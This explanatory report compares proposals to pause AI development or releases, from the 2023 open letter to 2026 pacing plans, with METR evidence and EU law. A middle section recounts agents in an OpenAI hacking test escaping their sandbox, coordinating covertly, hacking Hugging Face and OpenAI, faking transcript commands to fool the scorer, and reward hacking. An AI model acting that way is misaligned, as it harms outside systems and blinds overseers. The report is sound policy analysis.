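# Pausing AI development or pausing AI products: the arguments on each side and why a pause is thought implausible

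## What has been proposed, and what exactly would stop?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to some part of building or selling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signatories asked AI companies to stop training stronger systems for at least six months. In 2026, heads and staff of some of those companies began making related requests, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started to hold back parts of its own work.

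These proposals differ in what they would halt. Some would stop the training of stronger models, while others would let research continue and hold back only the products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants slower progress but rejects the word "pause". The differences are easiest to see by following one model from the first idea to the customer.

### The life of a model

A new model begins as a set of research ideas, such as cleaner data or a better training recipe. Researchers test these on small models first, because a small run takes little compute, and then use the ones that work in a large run.

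The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of data. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of text, which it does repeatedly on thousands of chips for weeks or months. This produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Companies guard the weights because anyone who has them can run the model.

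A pretrained model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. The company then trains it to follow instructions, refuse some of them and carry out long tasks, often by letting it attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever led to success. A company can repeat this training from the same pretrained model, so building a stronger model does not always require a new pretraining run.

Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the model throughout this process. They check what it can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, and look for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what the developers intended.

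Companies often use a model internally, in their own work, well before releasing it to the public, and some models they never release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the other as an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

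A company that releases a model to the public usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can later restrict the model or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the copies. Other developers can also train the downloaded model further, so part of the later-training stage can happen outside the original company and without its knowledge.

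AI companies use their models internally to help with the research that produces the next, more capable models. This is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats it as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the far end, which he calls "full RSI", each model would build its successor with no human stepping in or understanding the process. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. The industry had already moved some way along the spectrum. In June 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase.

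### Where a halt could fall

A *development pause* halts research or training that would produce more capable models, whether or not anyone sells them. Under a *release pause*, companies may build and study models but may not sell them or offer them to the public. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic provided examples of pauses at different stages. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the company's statement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. This was a small development pause, limited to one stage at one company, and Anthropic's other research continued. Anthropic also had a release pause in place, holding back the general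 release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The remaining measure was a *waiting period* on internal use. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise word for word, and the wording does not restrict other internal work, including safety research. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

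A *research compute cap* applies earlier in development than any of these. It limits the computing power a company may use for AI research and development, including small experiments as well as large training runs. Depending on the limit, it could slow research or nearly stop it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers such caps to rules that block individual models once they reach some level of capability without matching safeguards, as Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

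Governments can also order a halt, as the US government did at the release stage in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan described the administration as working with few rules and little transparency.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

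The central request of the March 2023 letter was for all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

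In the terms above, this is a development pause with a threshold. Nobody would have had to withdraw a product, so GPT-4 could have stayed on sale, and the signatories wanted researchers to keep making existing systems safer and more accurate. They wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". The drafters gave no test for "more powerful". They wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on such a finding. The pause was to last at least six months, and they specified nothing beyond that minimum.

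Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute's own count was 27,565. Some early names were false because the letter spread on social media before its planned publication and people maliciously added other people's names. The institute (2023) said it had since improved its checks, and it vouched for the signatories shown at the top, so the prominent names are more reliable than the total. The leading companies continued to train larger models.

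On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter and, on its face, much stronger statement. Its one sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The initial signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry. According to the institute, more than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the first day.

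Signatories disagree about what the statement demands. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording fits both readings, since the prohibition has no end date but does have conditions for lifting it. A harder problem is that the statement has no rule for deciding which present-day training runs count as developing superintelligence, so a company could accept it in full and still maintain that its next model isn't covered.

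"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published by staff of the frontier companies on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It would not stop any current work. The signatories worried that recursive self-improvement could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition presses each company and country not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they wanted to prepare mechanisms for later, not change the pace of development now. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also described the statement as "not a call to stop". The headline of CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* goes further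 than the statement does.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries on the first day, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous. A day later, thezvi reported 1,224. He also passed on a breakdown from the evening of 28 July: 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that is roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of each workforce. The signatories were therefore a small minority of employees, though a senior one that included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

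The signatories want different things. One from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and wanted the groundwork ready. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to have the choice of a pause rather than a pause itself.

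In early September, the lead state legislators behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) asked the labs to keep working together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

Amodei's own plan followed on 12 September, and Nolan (2026) covered it the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei set out three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

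- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic bound itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
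- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach arrangements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously.

The evaluators' job is to make it possible to check later promises. The slowing itself would come from the two kinds of coordination, neither of which Anthropic can bring about alone. Amodei did not say how long the slowdown should last, but he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

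Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, turned part of this into an outline for legislation. In it he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his outline includes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He would also let the government block a commercial release, or a company's internal training or use of a frontier model, where the risk to the public is unacceptable. Such a law would let the state halt individual models at almost any stage without halting AI development as a whole.

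Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, does want a general halt. At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 he described an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. The pause would exempt narrow models, such as voice models or DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It would be nearly the opposite of a release pause, because companies could go on selling inference (running their existing models for paying customers). In the meantime they could make those models more reliable, close security holes in them and help patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years.

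The AI Futures Project would stop work at an earlier stage of development than Hendrycks would. Lifland wrote on 1 December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If those talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

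The table sets the five main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What would stop | For whom | For how long, and until what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | All AI labs, with a government moratorium as the fallback | At least six months; labs and experts write safety protocols meanwhile |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone; the text has no exemptions | No fixed period; until broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
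| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing now | The US government would support work on tools for a later slowdown | Does not apply |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Nothing outright; capabilities would grow more slowly | Anthropic alone for the evaluators at first; companies in democracies and then other states for the coordination | No fixed period; long enough to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming it |
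| Hendrycks's call, November 2026 | The biggest training runs, except for narrow models | Frontier labs, which could still sell existing models | Indefinitely |

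## Why do some people want development itself to stop?

People who want to stop development, and not only sales, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than the methods for making models safe.
2. A model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.
3. Some of that harm could be permanent.
4. People would use the time gained by a pause to reduce the risk.
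5. Therefore developers should stop building more capable models, at least until the safety methods catch up.

The first four statements do not quite imply the fifth. Someone could accept all four and still reject a pause because it would cost too much or because rivals would ignore it. But the first question is whether the argument is right about the danger, and the evidence for its premises is uneven.

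### Are capabilities outrunning safety?

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If a task takes a human time *t*, the curve has the form

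$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

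*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, down from about seven months in the 2025 paper. At the new rate it grows tenfold in a year, rather than roughly tripling. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

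How fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones, because they come after the range in which longer tasks were barely harder.

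A more serious limit is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The narrowness matters less for this argument, because programming, machine learning and cybersecurity are the skills an AI would need to speed up AI research or break into computers.

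Some direct evidence on AI research comes from METR, which spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as weaker evidence that progress would then run away, because a shortage of computing power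 for experiments could still hold it back.

Progress in safety has no comparable doubling time, because researchers have no agreed unit for how safe a model is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead point out that developers still can't stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. Nor, they write, can developers stop models from lying or from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by an unintended shortcut. They argue that if these problems are still open, the much harder problem of aligning a superintelligence is unlikely to be solved in time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt.

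That is a reasonable inference but not a measurement, and safety methods do improve. In a 2023 public conversation with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng said that training models to follow instructions had made them much less toxic, and that he preferred putting more effort into safety to a blanket pause. The best evidence that such improvements have not kept up comes from the summer of 2026.

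### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws on its own. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet and out of the company's other systems. Each agent should have worked alone.

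The company ran tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The test environment gave them access to Artifactory, a tool that stores software packages, and they used it as a message board. One agent that was running out of its computing budget handed its work to a successor with a larger one, which then assigned jobs to others. Agents also found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

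METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the week of 7 to 13 July and counted more than 70,000 messages and files on a board the agents used, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Most of the agents under test never found the board. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) points out that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack took part.

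Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, among other intrusions. On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool the company used to watch for intruders.

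Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did it to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. This surprised the investigators. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports having assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. They had already worked out a cheat that would produce the answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents faked them to fool the scorer, but human reviewers would rely on the same transcripts.

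OpenAI said the actions were an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Its investigation also found that training may have encouraged this behavior. Models had sometimes earned a reward after using a forbidden method, and one had broken into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit.

None of this required a product launch, which shows that a model can do harm before release. Two models were involved, and the one that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

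It is less clear whether a halt is the right remedy. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. An internal team had also seen an agent using the message board in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. On this reading, OpenAI needed better security and more attentive people. A development pause starting on 1 July wouldn't have prevented the attack either, because the model already existed and companies could still test existing models during a pause. It would only have kept the next group of agents from being more capable. That may be worth a lot if Ryan Greenblatt, another of the investigators, is right that nobody yet has a good way to oversee large groups of agents.

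### Could the harm be permanent?

Amodei grants that the July attack hurt nobody and that its economic cost was minimal. He worries about a group with the same faults and greater abilities. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double about two to three times in that period, though the horizon doesn't measure hacking alone.

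People could recover and learn from even a disaster of that size. Scher and colleagues think humanity can probably survive mass unemployment, large cyberattacks and even the wars that AI might help to start. But they think people could not reverse the arrival of AI systems capable enough to take control from them for good, and that this would plausibly end in extinction.

People normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it. In 2023, LeCun argued that AI is not qualitatively different. Early cars had bad brakes and there were no traffic signals, he said, and driving became safer gradually, as flying did. If he's right, pausing before AI fails is premature, because engineers learn what to fix from the failures. But this method doesn't work if people can't recover from an early failure.

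Nobody can calculate how likely that is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Both figures are expert opinions. Amodei objects to treating the odds as fixed, since they depend on how people build and govern the technology.

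LeCun's deeper reason for doubt was that people seek to dominate because they are a social species, while AI systems will have whatever objectives their designers give them, including submissive ones. In the Hugging Face incident, however, hundreds of agents attacked another company or deceived a scorer, though nobody at OpenAI had given them that objective. This shows that designers can't yet choose a model's aims as freely as LeCun assumed, though it doesn't show that a more capable system would try to dominate people.

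The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist who thought society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI, and then act on it. In *It's worse* (Gans, 2026), he wrote that the METR and Redwood report was that evidence, and that it had come much sooner than he had imagined. He did not claim to know what to do, and thought there were no good options. Cotra went further, writing that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and no one has defined the scale, but she had read the transcripts.

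### What would people do with the extra time?

The main objection to a pause is that the extra time would be useless. In 2023 LeCun and Ng made it on grounds of timing. Both thought human-level AI was decades away. Ng imagined a 50-year journey and couldn't see how a six-month stop at the start would help with the remaining forty-nine and a half years. LeCun compared it to making jet engines safe before anyone has invented the aeroplane. (They also thought governments should regulate products rather than research.)

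Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, for a slightly different reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and test ways to prevent it.

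LeCun and Ng's timetable now looks too slow. Ng said any escape by an AI was decades away, or perhaps centuries. A little over three years later, the Hugging Face agents got out of a locked environment and into other companies' computers, though they were not the kind of system Ng had in mind, one that outwits billions of people. METR's results on open-ended work show that AI has not reached human level at everything, but the claim that there is nothing yet to make safe is no longer true.

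Even in 2023, the objection did not apply to the shared safety protocols and outside audits that the open letter had asked for, because neither depended on having models worth experimenting on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since given another use for the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, he spoke of pacing development so that society could "harden" around new levels of capability, which would include repairing the software that AI can now break into.

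Amodei's reason for slowing down can also be used to argue against a full stop. If stronger models teach researchers more, the next model will be more useful to study than the present one, and a halt would prevent researchers from studying it. A halt would also deny them a better research assistant, since AI companies hope to use AI to speed up safety research. Someone who wants development to stop has to reply that the existing models are enough for now. Amodei's gold mine metaphor gives that reply some support, because if the insight is almost endless, researchers wouldn't run out of it during a pause of a year or two.

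The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to work out with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI in that time, even with AI helping in the research. In that view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and Scher and colleagues allow for decades.

Part of this disagreement is about how far the risk needs to fall. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could *greatly reduce* it, and Lifland is asking what would make it *very small*. Both could be right. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, cutting it to 5% would greatly reduce it but still leave a risk that no regulator would accept from a power station. They also disagree about how hard alignment is, and there isn't much evidence to settle that. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and he added in November that Anthropic would stop if it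 "ever came to believe differently", while the AI Futures Project would rather stop first.

The premise also assumes that companies would use the time for safety work rather than simply wait. After the breach, for example, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Its plans included stronger isolation for research systems, monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work, and a central team for handling incidents. These repairs are useful, but a company can make them in months, and they don't include the research that Lifland thinks will take years. A long pause would need some way to keep that research going after the incident had faded from memory.

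### The argument from consent

Another argument for stopping is that a few companies are imposing a risk on everyone else without asking. This argument doesn't depend on how fast capabilities grow or on what researchers could do with a year. Because of this objection, the 2025 superintelligence statement would lift its prohibition only with both scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

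The objection applies more strongly to development than to sales, because people can at least in principle refuse to use a product they distrust, but they can't opt out of a company's experiments. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. Scher and colleagues add that societies routinely insist on strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against dangers hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give for AI.

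Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. But on this argument, a company's choice to slow down isn't enough, because the company still makes the decision. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replying to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

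Consent is a weaker basis for a long pause than it seems, because governments regularly permit risky technologies without asking each citizen, and most people accept that an elected legislature can decide for them. If Congress held a proper debate and voted to let frontier training continue, American voters could hardly complain that they weren't consulted, though the danger would be just as great. People in other countries could still complain, because they would share the risk of extinction without having had a vote.

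## Would it be enough to hold back products while research goes on?

A pause on releases seems an obvious compromise because it would let research continue. It would be enough if nearly all of AI's harm came from customers using it. The Hugging Face incident shows that some harm occurs before release, but one incident isn't enough to determine how much of the danger arises inside companies and how much after release.

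### Two views from early 2023

The idea is slightly older than the open letter. In February 2023, psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus and Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner proposed "controlled AI research with a pause on large-scale AI deployment" in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* They were reacting to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known inside the company as Sydney. Within about a week of its launch, the chatbot had sent users messages about harming and blackmailing them, and had told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

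Marcus and Rempel Garner considered three options. Governments could leave the companies alone, which the two writers thought foolhardy after the experience of social media. Governments could ban the new systems outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had suggested, but humanity might lose a technology that could transform science and medicine. The two writers chose the option in between. Research would continue under ethical and safety rules, but companies could not release open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of people until governments had an effective way to make sure the chatbots were safe.

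Two months later LeCun and Ng drew the same line between products and research while arguing against the open letter in an online discussion covered by VentureBeat. "I'm all for regulating products that get in the hands of people," LeCun said, but he saw no point in regulating research and development. He thought that would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make the technology better and safer. Ng was warier of regulation in general and thought a law to pause AI would be terrible innovation policy.

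Both pairs separate research from products, but they disagree about who has to prove what. Under the Marcus and Rempel Garner plan, a company would have to produce evidence of safety before a wide release. LeCun would let the company try its product on a small scale and have someone stop it if the trial revealed real rather than imagined harm. His approach is ordinary product regulation, and it would not hold products back by default.

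LeCun also used "research" in a narrow sense. He said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because the company no longer published how its models worked. He said that whether to stop product development was "a question". People who cite him in defence of frontier training may overlook that he counted secret commercial training as product development.

Ng accepted restrictions on some research, and that exception matters even more now. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on containment rules for certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Ng thought they were right to restrict that research, because a new virus could escape from a laboratory and even the most powerful government could not then contain it. He rejected the comparison with AI because he saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping and thought governments could make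 companies shut down their servers if something went wrong. The second reason has held up better than the first. If research should be regulated when something harmful can escape from the laboratory, then some AI research now qualifies.

### Where the law draws the line

European law already separates research from products in roughly this way. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that developers build and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts any research, testing or development that takes place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the articles, gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason and extends the second exemption to research aimed at a product. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside that exemption, so a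 company can't avoid the Act by describing a trial on the public as research.

In July 2026, legislators amended the EU AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed other parts of Article 2 but left both research exemptions alone. Much of its effect is to delay the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027. The amended Act's *Article 60a* also lets member states allow companies to test AI in certain regulated products under real-world conditions, if the company first agrees a testing plan with the authorities.

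For the largest general-purpose models, some duties begin well before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in training. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and carries systemic risk. Once a model counts as general-purpose, the duties apply from the start of pretraining, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. But the rules require companies to notify, assess and document, and a company that does so doesn't need permission to begin a training run.

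It is an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Pistillo finds the arguments for coverage stronger, partly because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. If the Act does cover such models, whether one is exempt depends largely on what counts as scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it would count as scientific. Using a model to get more out of a company's chips would count as product-oriented research, and the exemption would not apply once the model was in use. The boundary is blurry, though, because a finding from pure research may end up in the next commercial model.

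A legislature that wanted a release pause could therefore borrow existing definitions, but it would inherit these doubts along with them.

In drug approval, which Marcus and Rempel Garner gave as their main precedent, regulation begins much earlier. The regulator is involved from the start, and a new drug moves from small trials to larger ones as the evidence for its safety grows. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. But most obligations on AI companies begin when they release a system to outsiders.

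The analogy therefore supports more than a release pause. Under similar rules, AI companies would have to show an outside body their plan for testing a model before they started, and report what happened during the tests. This fits the word "controlled" in the Marcus and Rempel Garner proposal, but it is the regulation of research that LeCun opposed.

The comparison with drugs also makes the problem look easier than it is. An experimental drug mostly endangers the people who take it, and those in a trial have volunteered. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release, as with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, suits products whose main risk is to the consumer but is inadequate for AI. Unlike an unreleased drug, an unreleased AI model could break into another company's computers or help design the next model.

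### Which harms each pause would reach

The table compares the two pauses on eight kinds of harm. It assumes that everyone obeys, that both pauses apply only to new models, and that companies can keep selling their existing products. Under a development pause, companies could also release models they had finished before it began.

| Harm | Would a release pause reach it? | Would a development pause reach it? |
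|---|---|---|
| Fraud and misinformation | Partly. Fraudsters would get no better tools but would keep the ones they have. | Partly. Their tools would stop improving once companies had released their finished models. |
| Harm to users, such as dangerous advice or emotional dependence | Yes, from new models. | Only from models that companies have not yet built. |
| Job loss | Partly. Employers could not buy new models but could go on adopting old ones. | Partly. Employers could adopt everything built so far. |
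| Cyberattacks by users | Yes, where the attack needs a new model's abilities. | Partly. Attackers could still use the abilities of the best finished models. |
| Stolen models | Barely. The weights would still exist. | Partly. Thieves could take only the models that already exist. |
| Accidents in testing | No. | Partly. Tests of existing models would go on, but no test would involve a stronger one. |
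| Loss of control during internal use | No. | Partly. Companies could still lose control of an existing model. |
| Recursive self-improvement | No. It might even speed up. | Yes, if the pause covers research and small experiments as well as large training runs. |

A release pause works best against harms that depend on customers having access to the model. Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because a criminal with access to a much better hacking model could do a lot of damage before anyone fixed the vulnerable software. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 for this reason.

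A development pause would do little at first about the more familiar harms. Most businesses are still learning to use the models they can already buy, so many jobs could be lost without any further progress in AI. Neither pause would stop someone from running a scam with an open-weight model already on their computer.

The effect of a release pause on model theft is harder to judge. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But they expect internal models to attract more thieves as the gap between internal and public models widens, and a release pause would widen it. A thief who had the weights would ignore the pause and could train away the safety measures.

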